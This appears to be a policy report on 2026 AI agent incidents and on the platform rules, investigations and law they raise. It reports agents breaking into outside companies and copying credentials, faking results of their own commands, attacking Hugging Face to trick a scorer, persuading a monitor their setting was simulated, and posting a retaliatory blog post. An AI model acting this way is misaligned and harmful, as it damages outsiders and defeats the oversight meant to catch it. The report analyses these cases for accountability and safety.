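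In the latest ruling, a Californian federal judge removed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). The Ninth Circuit based its decision on which computer contacted Amazon, so the case may now depend on whether the assistant works differently on those devices. The judge has not decided whether Perplexity broke the law on them.

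#### Is the user's permission enough?

So far, the user's permission has protected Perplexity under the anti-hacking law, at least where the user's own browser carries out the actions. Amazon can still block the agent, close accounts or sue over its terms of service.

An earlier case shows that such a contract claim can succeed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn, had probably not broken the anti-hacking law. The case then went back to a lower court, which found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ.

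The customer may be the one in breach of the platform's terms. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not held liable. In September Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and warned customers that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Many of those customers had probably never read the conditions, while Meta presumably had. Meta chose to offer Muse for shopping on Amazon and declined Amazon's request to remove the store, so it seems unfair for the customer to bear the consequences alone.

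#### Why platforms object

Amazon says apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage.

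Some of Amazon's other complaints are commercial, such as that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Perplexity mocked this commercial interest in its response to the lawsuit, saying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Amazon's security complaint is the stronger one. A service that holds login details for many customers would be an attractive target for thieves, and Amazon would have to deal with the resulting fraud. A customer who wants to skip the advertisements does Amazon no comparable harm. But Amazon's terms exclude agents whichever reason is behind them, and a court enforcing the terms as a contract may never have to decide which reason was the real one.

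### What platforms can do

Platforms have more immediate tools than lawsuits, starting with their terms of service, which give them grounds to act. GitHub's terms allow a person to set up an account for automated use but make that person responsible for what it does. In principle, this means every such account has a responsible owner, but GitHub may have only an email address to identify that person.

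Removing an account achieves little if registration is easy. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Mythos 5 finally got its PyPI account by finding a free email provider that did not ask for a phone number. The strength of PyPI's registration check therefore depended on the least demanding email provider it accepted.

Rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given time. Suppose an agent submits one change an hour for 59 hours, the length of MJ Rathbun's active stretch. If each change takes a maintainer ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take nearly ten hours. If new accounts could submit only two changes in any 24 hours, the maintainer would get at most six, which would take an hour. The limit would not have stopped the blog post, because the agent had to publish it only once.

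Package registries can also remove malicious code automatically, as PyPI did with the Mythos 5 package within the hour. But scanning can also create risk, as when the security company's scanner leaked credentials to the agent. Lowenstein Sandler observe that the scanner worked as designed but became part of the attack. Scanners are safer on machines that hold no real credentials and cannot reach anything important.

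Companies that use packages can protect themselves by setting their software to ignore any release less than a few days old, which gives scanners time to find problems. A one-day delay would have kept the Mythos 5 package out of an ordinary company's systems. Delays also hold back urgent security fixes, unless someone makes an exception for them. They work only because someone else checks new packages straight away, as the security companies that ran the Mythos 5 package did.

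### Identifying agents

After the Matplotlib episode, Shambaugh called for rules, which platforms would have to enforce, on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding those owners liable. The two main ways to identify an agent can be used together.

One is to give each agent an identifier linked to a responsible person:

1. The deployer registers with an issuer, which could be the developer, a platform or an independent registry, and proves who they are.
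2. The issuer gives the agent an identifier and keeps the deployer's details private.
3. The agent presents the identifier when it opens an account or uses a website.
4. The website asks the issuer whether the identifier is still valid.
5. If the agent causes trouble, the victim reports the identifier. The issuer can then contact the deployer, cancel the identifier or, if a court orders it, reveal the deployer's name.

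MJ Rathbun's owner could have stayed anonymous to the public under this system, but Shambaugh could have reached them on the first day.

The other way is to sign web requests, which makes an agent's label hard to forge. Anyone can write anything in a user-agent string, so a malicious program can claim to be a well-known company's agent. A signature works as follows:

1. The company or person running the agent creates two matching cryptographic keys. They keep the private key secret and publish the public one at a known web address.
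2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the site's address and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed those parts or signed with a different key.
4. The website then decides whether to allow, limit or refuse the request.

An open web standard called HTTP Message Signatures sets out how to sign web requests. The signature shows only that someone with the private key sent the request. To find a responsible person, the website also needs an identifier, which provides a record of who owns the key.

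| Method | What the platform learns | How an agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the software calls itself | Send an ordinary browser's name |
| Account with an email address | Someone controls that address | Use a free address or another person's account |
| Identifier from an issuer | An issuer knows who is responsible | Present none, or steal one |
| Signed request | The holder of a certain key sent it | Leave requests unsigned, or steal a key |

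#### Agents that hide

None of these methods exposes an agent that pretends to be a person, because an unsigned request from an agent can look like any other visitor's. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented several human reviewers, and it would have had no reason to put an identifier on them. Agents can also use another's identity, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with a GitHub access token that another agent had left in public. A platform that checked the token would have found it valid.

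A platform could refuse all unidentified visitors, but people would have to prove that they are human or give up their anonymity. That is a lot to ask of someone reading a web page, but it may be reasonable for riskier actions, such as publishing a package that thousands of companies might install.

Honest deployers also have a reason to hide what their agent is if identifying it gets it blocked. Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant makes commercial sense, since Amazon had already said it would not allow the assistant in. Identification will spread more easily if platforms give identified agents some benefit, such as higher rate limits, instead of using the label only to block them.

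Identification is therefore most useful against careless deployers, since malicious ones would avoid it by not registering. MJ Rathbun's owner, who said they meant no harm, may have been careless rather than malicious.

### Should volunteers be the last barrier?

In both the Matplotlib case and AISI's July test, an unpaid maintainer stopped the agent's code. There are good reasons for maintainers to have the final decision about their projects. They understand the code better than GitHub or the agent's developer does, and they have to review submissions from people anyway. A platform that decided for them could shut out agents that some projects welcome.

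But relying on them for safety is a mistake. Submitting code takes an agent's owner very little effort, while every submission takes up a volunteer's time. Maintainers can also become targets for rejecting code. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, having already removed personal information from data brokers' files and frozen credit reports, and had enough free time to publish a reply the same day, but warned that "The next thousand people won't be ready."

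Maintainers did not agree to check the work of other organisations' agents. A company can train and pay its own reviewers and make sure that enough are on duty, but a deployer does not know whether the volunteer who receives its agent's code is careful, tired or on holiday. When deciding what the agent may do unsupervised, the deployer should assume that nobody will catch a mistake.

Platforms could reduce maintainers' work by letting projects automatically refuse submissions from unidentified agents, limiting new accounts by default and giving maintainers a fast way to report agents that retaliate. More simply, the deployer could require an agent to get its approval before publishing anything about a named person. If MJ Rathbun's owner had read the post first, and their later regret was sincere, it would not have been published.

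## Who should warn those affected and investigate afterwards?

Unlike the Matplotlib maintainer, most of the outsiders in the 2026 testing incidents could not see that an agent had attacked. They depended on the organisations behind the agents to notice the damage, warn them and find out how it had happened.

### When each side found out

All dates in the table are from 2026. "Responsible organisation" here means the one whose models or tests reached the outsider.

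| Incident | When agents acted | When the responsible organisation knew | When it or its partner told outsiders | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents at Irregular | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic had not reached one company by 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident at Irregular | January | August | By September | September |
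| OpenAI's incident at Irregular | Date not published | OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before publication | 4 August |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 21 July |

In Anthropic's cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. At least twelve weeks passed between the earliest of the first three and their discovery. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified the three incidents the next day and contacted Irregular and the victims on Monday 27 July.

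The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing and might never have known without its warning. Mythos 5 had copied a security company's login credentials to a collection point outside the company, and Opus 4.7 had taken credentials from another business. A company that doesn't know about a theft has no reason to change its passwords, so anyone who found the stolen credentials could have used them while they still worked, though Anthropic has not reported that anyone did. Waiting over the weekend added little to a delay of months, but it was avoidable, because the victims could have changed their passwords before anyone understood why the network was open.

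The victims of the January incident waited longest. The agent had read one person's personal information, and Anthropic did not find out for at least six months.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and cut off the agents on 13 July, so OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own models did not prolong it. But the delay left Hugging Face looking for an unknown attacker. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face also had to work out for itself what the intruder had taken.

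OpenAI's agents also kept running in the week after the break-in. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They could instead have broken into another outside organisation's systems.

OpenAI had also missed chances to act before the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. That same day, other agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but its agents were already misusing other people's Hugging Face accounts. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and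 response still did not know how much the agents were communicating, so the team's observations had not reached the people who could act on them.

OpenAI did promptly warn one outside company, JFrog, which makes the software for OpenAI's package service. On 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken over the service, OpenAI reported the flaw they had used. Security teams have a long-standing custom of reporting flaws privately to the maker, but no equally settled one for telling people that an agent has used their account.

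AISI was the quickest to act. Its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It told GitHub before publishing and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted, but it took six days to tell OpenAI. The delay probably did not harm the GitHub users, because the agents had already stopped. But other testers may have been running the same models with open internet access, and OpenAI could not warn them until it knew about the incident.

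The organisation that first identifies a victim should therefore warn it, even if another organisation caused the problem. In Anthropic's cases, Anthropic identified the victims first because it had the transcripts. The warning can leave the question of fault for later, but it should say when the agent was active, which accounts it used and what it copied or changed, because the victim needs those facts to protect itself.

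### Searching old records

Anthropic wanted to publish its first findings quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the 141,006 runs. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which models had also had internet access, and these included the January incident. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which was preparing to investigate.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included tests unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

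The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits the larger search with finding the incidents, but Anthropic already knew about all four when that search began. The January case was found during preparations for an outside investigation, before the investigators started work.

At ten minutes each, reading the 9.2 million transcripts in the larger search by hand would take one person more than 750 years of full-time work. But using Claude to read them has a known weakness. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had argued so persistently that its surroundings were simulated that the monitor accepted the claim.

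The wide search did catch that incident, which is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would find all four 1 time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Milder incidents may also remain unreported, because Anthropic reported only those of similar or worse severity.

Few other organisations have searched as widely, so the lack of reported incidents elsewhere is weak evidence that there were none. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found 44 cases at major developers in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done. Most of the public had not heard of such behaviour until the break-ins two months later.

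The Next Web observes that a legal duty to report begins only once a company knows about an incident, and that finding incidents takes a lot of work. A company that never searches has nothing to report, so the most careful developer can look the most dangerous. AISI has said it is auditing its past evaluations. Other testers could start with their network logs, which take much less work to search than transcripts. A test that was supposed to be offline should show no outside traffic, so someone should read the transcript of any run whose logs show a connection.

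### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack appears to be the only outside inquiry into these incidents with published findings. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

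Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. None of the seven questions covered staff decisions, so the investigators could not assess the advice on 27 June to let the run continue, although it fell within the agreed dates.

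The researchers had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI, but returned twice to see more data. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196, selected with a simpler search for agents that used the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

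Until the third visit, the investigators thought that PHASEONE, a name that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. They then learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that assigned work to hundreds of others.

The investigation also changed the accepted explanation for the attack. Many accounts, including Willison's, had described it as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

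Impossible tasks also contributed. The designers of the ExploitGym test estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the intended method. Agents given such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. Many then joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the results of their own commands. The examples investigators found were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed better fakes. Anyone investigating an agent from its transcripts has to consider that the agent may have altered them.

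The investigators had other limits:

- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.
- They could not run the other model, which had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had locked it away.
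- They could publish only thirty passages of the models' original reasoning and had to paraphrase the rest.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the work. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. An investigator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle.

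### METR's agreements with Anthropic and AISI

METR has better terms for its investigation of Anthropic's incidents. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

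The investigation started slowly. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was talking to METR, was still only planning the review on 31 August, and announced the signed agreement in September. Eight weeks from then would have passed by late November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when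 they depended on redacted material.

Anthropic had redacted nothing in the review by Jurkovic and colleagues two weeks earlier, but those reviewers had seen only a risk report and knew fewer secrets. The two subjects are too different for a strict comparison, but deeper access probably means that more of the evidence stays private. The hacking investigation may be less affected, since transcripts of a break-in reveal less about how to build a better model than evidence about training does, and training evidence would be harder to publish.

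AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too, but they had not yet agreed on the scope. No result appears to have been published. If all these reviews go ahead, METR will have examined a British government institute and two of the largest developers, and could compare them in a way that nobody else can. But METR also works with all three, and no other organisation is checking its conclusions.

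### The case for finding root causes

In late July, METR proposed that companies systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and what caused it. They would examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

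The table compares the access that METR asked for with what it has received.

| What METR asked for | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Discussed in July |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps | Includes transcripts from outside the incident period |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
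| Search the training data | Outside the scope | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, with a possible extension |

METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests would give the strongest evidence about causes, but they are expensive, and outsiders could not do them without a lot of help from the developer.

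The OpenAI case shows why the training data matters. OpenAI found in its own investigation that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their environment. In one example that Axios describes, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. If training encouraged the attack on Hugging Face, much of the responsibility goes back to choices OpenAI made months earlier. METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine those choices, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

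Such investigations take time, and victims can't wait months to hear what happened. METR therefore suggests that narrower early investigations could provide the basic facts. The first visit to OpenAI was something like this. The PHASEONE mistake and Anthropic's July report show that early findings can need correcting later, which is a reason to label the first account provisional, but not to delay it.

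### Should reviews be blameless?

Anthropic described its response in July as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless review, investigators assume that staff acted sensibly given what they knew and look for the conditions that allowed a mistake to do harm. The practice is common in software companies and resembles how the aviation industry handles accidents.

People tend to hide mistakes when they expect punishment. The OpenAI staff who let the run continue on 27 June know best why it seemed safe, and nobody can fix the problem without hearing their reasons. Aviation regulators have accepted this argument for decades. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though not for accidents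 or crimes.

Anthropic's September assessment suggests that this approach can produce frank reports. Anthropic withdrew its own more favourable judgement, published the transcript of its most worrying incident and admitted that its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

In the US, however, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and decides their probable cause. The Board is independent of the aviation regulator and can compel people to hand over evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts, but the Board writes the conclusions. AI companies have adopted aviation's leniency but have no such independent investigator.

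The incidents of 2026 partly support this objection. For at least six weeks or so, the public had only Anthropic's judgement that its models were mostly not to blame, and that judgement was wrong. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" but left its handling of such warnings to a separate internal review. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the prompt it had given its agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by describing the instructions.

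Governments need the same scrutiny. AISI wrote its own incident report, described itself there as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", and chose its own outside reviewer. AISI has the expertise to investigate accidents at AI companies, but someone else would have to investigate accidents in AISI's tests. The US government similarly made its National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation because an investigator may need to criticise the department.

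Victims can also check an organisation's account of its own failure. Hugging Face published a detailed technical report on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own, so readers can compare the two. Readers cannot make this comparison for Anthropic's incidents because the companies involved remain unnamed. Anonymity protects those companies from embarrassment and further attacks, but an independent investigator could interview them without publishing their names.

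An investigator can be lenient with staff without being lenient with their employer. A report could leave out the name of the engineer who missed a conflicting domain and still state that Irregular's check had failed. Courts and prosecutors can look for fault separately. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, and the prospect of more subpoenas may make staff less willing to talk. US aviation law addresses this problem by barring courts from using the Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a claim for damages, while letting them use its factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents would let staff speak more freely and still leave victims the evidence they need to seek compensation.

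## Who is legally liable to an outsider who is harmed?

As of 5 December 2026, no outsider appears to have sued for damages over the 2026 incidents, and no prosecutor has announced charges. No settlement is public, though victims may have settled privately. The lawsuits so far come from campaign groups and the State of California. Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

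Lawyers therefore have to reason from older law, and a simplified version of the Irregular incidents shows how much that law covers. Suppose a tester builds an environment that it believes is sealed, but a wrong setting leaves it open to the internet. A developer supplies an unreleased model with its safeguards off and a prompt stating that it is offline. The model cannot reach its fictional target, finds a real company with the same name, guesses a password and copies the customer database without deleting anything. Three months later the developer discovers the run and warns the company, which spends $60,000 on investigating and securing its systems and loses $40,000 of business when it tells its customers.

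### Has anyone committed a crime?

An AI model cannot be a defendant, because it is not a legal person. A prosecutor would have to charge the developer, the tester or someone who works for them, and prove that person's or company's state of mind.

In the US, a prosecutor would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Amazon used against Perplexity. *Cybercrime and the Law*, a Congressional Research Service report, counts seven kinds of conduct that the act prohibits. The closest to the example is when someone, in the words of the official text on GovInfo, "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it.

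The staff in the example intended the model to break into a computer, but only a simulated one that the tester owned. Because they wrongly believed the network was sealed, they never intended to enter anyone else's system. This matters because Congress raised the standard from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee behind the change said it wanted to exclude people who get into someone else's files by mistake.

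The model's own beliefs have no such effect. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model kept attacking after concluding that its target was probably real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). A human hacker who did that would have the required intent from that moment on. But nobody at Anthropic or Irregular was reading the model's output during the run, so no person knew what it had concluded. A prosecutor could argue that a model's conclusions should be attributed to the company, much as employees' knowledge sometimes is, but no court appears to have accepted this.

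#### Is recklessness enough?

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness could replace intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to the CFAA's recklessness provision and argue that a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet could be recklessly ignoring a known risk. *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, an American article on Mondaq, starts from the opposite view, that the CFAA requires intent and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

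The wording favours the second reading. Under the recklessness provision, a person must intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage by doing so. The Act defines damage as impairing data or a system, so merely copying a database may not count. Opus 4.7's deletion of the user account would be a better example, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

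In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and disabled many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that it was enough that he had intended the unauthorised access, even though he had not meant to do damage.

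Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Irregular wanted their agents to stay inside. The same difference weakens the other precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite, in which a court let car owners sue Porsche over a faulty remote update. Porsche meant to send the update to the cars, even though it did not mean to damage their systems.

In June 2026, a US executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face legal risks that did not exist a few months earlier. The order makes prosecution more likely but cannot change what prosecutors must prove.

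Evidence about what staff knew could change the outcome. If the tester's engineers had seen outside traffic in their logs and let the runs continue, a prosecutor could argue that they knew where the agents were going or had deliberately avoided finding out. Some OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone there knew about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening.

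#### The British law

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* puts more weight on knowledge. Under section 1, a person commits a crime by causing a computer to do something with intent to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, so a tester that told an agent to break into whatever it found could not defend itself by saying it had no specific victim in mind. The tester in the example has a good defence because it thought only its own machines were within reach.

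Section 3 covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but they too must know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

An English-law commentary on Mondaq gives a different reason why the Act would not apply, namely that the Act is written for a "person", while AI has no legal personhood and a computer cannot form an intention. This seems to overlook the person who starts the agent. Section 1 covers anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function", which includes someone who starts an agent. If a person deliberately sent an agent to steal data from a stranger's server, the agent's lack of personhood would not help them. The Act would not apply in the example because whoever started the agent lacked the knowledge that the offence requires.

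At present, a merely careless tester probably commits no hacking offence in either country. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

### Permission to test

The developer and the tester both agreed to the test, but neither could consent for the outsider. Under the UK Act, only someone entitled to control access to a computer can consent to that access. In an opinion article on the Hugging Face attack, Blanchette applies the same rule to OpenAI, saying it could authorise an evaluation in its own environment but not in Hugging Face's. An outsider does not consent by having a weak password or a name that matches the one in the test.

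So the model's access in the example was unauthorised, whatever anyone believed. The mistake may save the staff from a conviction, but it does not make the access lawful or mean the outsider has to bear the loss.

The CFAA also lets victims sue, but they must prove the same intent that a prosecutor would. Most must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The $60,000 of investigation and repair would easily meet that threshold. The $40,000 of lost business probably would not count, because the Act covers lost revenue only when it results from an interruption of service. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design, so an outsider cannot avoid the intent requirement by arguing that the model was badly made.

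### Negligence

Negligence is the obvious claim for the outsider to bring because it does not require intent. The outsider has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable organisation, and caused a loss that courts will compensate.

In the example, the tester's breach was that it did not try to reach an outside address before the test, an attempt that would have succeeded. The developer's mistakes were to give the model false information and no scope, and to rely on a sandbox it had not checked. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved each reduction in safeguards, because a documented analysis can be a good defence. The same record could help the outsider if it shows that someone raised the risk and went ahead anyway.

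#### Was the harm foreseeable?

Duty and breach both depend partly on whether a reasonable organisation would have foreseen the harm. The English commentary on Mondaq notes that OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented" but expected such incidents to become more common. It therefore raises the possibility that the first escape was unforeseeable and only later ones foreseeable.

California's attorney general rejects that defence even for the first escape. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI will contest these allegations, but its own warnings weaken its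 case.

The Irregular incidents are harder to assess. The earliest break-ins by Anthropic's models came months before any developer had disclosed one, so foreseeability would be easier to dispute there than in a test run today. But a tester could know that a hacking exercise belongs on a closed network without foreseeing what a model would do, and Irregular had meant to use one.

In an intellectual property case, a Texas federal judge refused on 4 December to let a company suing Cisco and Fortinet use AI tools on their source code, according to Law360's *No AI Review Of Code In Cisco, Fortinet IP Case, Judge Says* (2026). The judge accepted a "cognizable risk" that the tools might break out of their sandbox, even though the company had said its computers would be offline. The ruling concerned a confidentiality order and is not binding in negligence cases, but it would make it harder for a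 tester to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

#### Causation and loss

The developer and the tester both contributed to the break-in, and either could have prevented it. In California, a victim can generally collect all of its economic losses from any one of the defendants responsible. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the tester and 30% on the developer, the outsider could still recover all of its economic losses from the developer, which would then have to pursue the tester for its share. A jury might reduce the award because the outsider used a password that a model could guess.

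The outsider's claim in the example could fail because nobody was hurt and nothing broke, so the whole $100,000 is financial loss. English courts, and courts in many US states, usually refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence unless the two sides had a special relationship. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income after a nearby gas leak. The outsider could argue that a company running hacking tests has a special responsibility to the owners of the systems it might reach. US courts have disagreed over how the rule applies to stolen data, so the outcome could depend on the state.

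The people whose records were in the database may also have claims. UK and EU data protection law allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but each person would have to prove the harm and might recover very little. Most of the data agents took in 2026 does not appear to have been personal, but Opus 4.7 downloaded user records and Opus 4.6 read one person's information.

### "An AI did it"

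Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the example, the ban would cover the developer, which made the model, and the tester, which used it, so neither could argue that the model chose the target.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, cites the law in its case against OpenAI. LASST wrote in a post about the case that developers cannot avoid the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

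AB 316 only stops defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted by itself. They can still dispute causation, say that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. OpenAI, for example, could tell a Californian court that no reasonable company would have expected its agents to find an unknown flaw in its package service. That argument relies on much of the same evidence as the barred one, so judges will have to distinguish between them.

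AB 316 also creates no new right to sue. An outsider still needs a claim such as negligence, and still faces that claim's difficulties about loss. Because AB 316 is part of California's civil law, it does not affect what a prosecutor has to prove.

### When the tester is a contractor

A company is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work but not for an independent contractor's negligence. A private tester like Irregular would normally be a contractor, so the developer in the example would not automatically be liable for the wrong network setting.

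US courts make exceptions, two of which could apply. A company may be liable if it hires a contractor for work that is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions, which fairly describes a hacking test with the safeguards off. It may also be liable for any parts of the work it kept control over. The developer in the example wrote part of the prompt and ran the model on its own servers, where it could have stopped the run.

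The outsider may not need either exception, because they can also sue the developer for its own mistakes. In the real case, Anthropic publicly accepted that either company could have caught the open connection, so it would be hard to argue that only the tester was careless.

In law, an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts on someone else's behalf and whose acts can bind them, so an AI agent does not qualify. American legal scholars generally treat a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's assistant.

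### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between this standard and negligence as a core dispute about agents. The choice also matters for ordinary users. In an Australian case Axios reports, a user asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

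US courts already apply strict liability to a few "ultrahazardous" or abnormally dangerous activities. The usual example is blasting with explosives. Courts ask, broadly, whether the activity is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even when people are careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that courts could use this existing doctrine to decide who pays when AI models go wrong.

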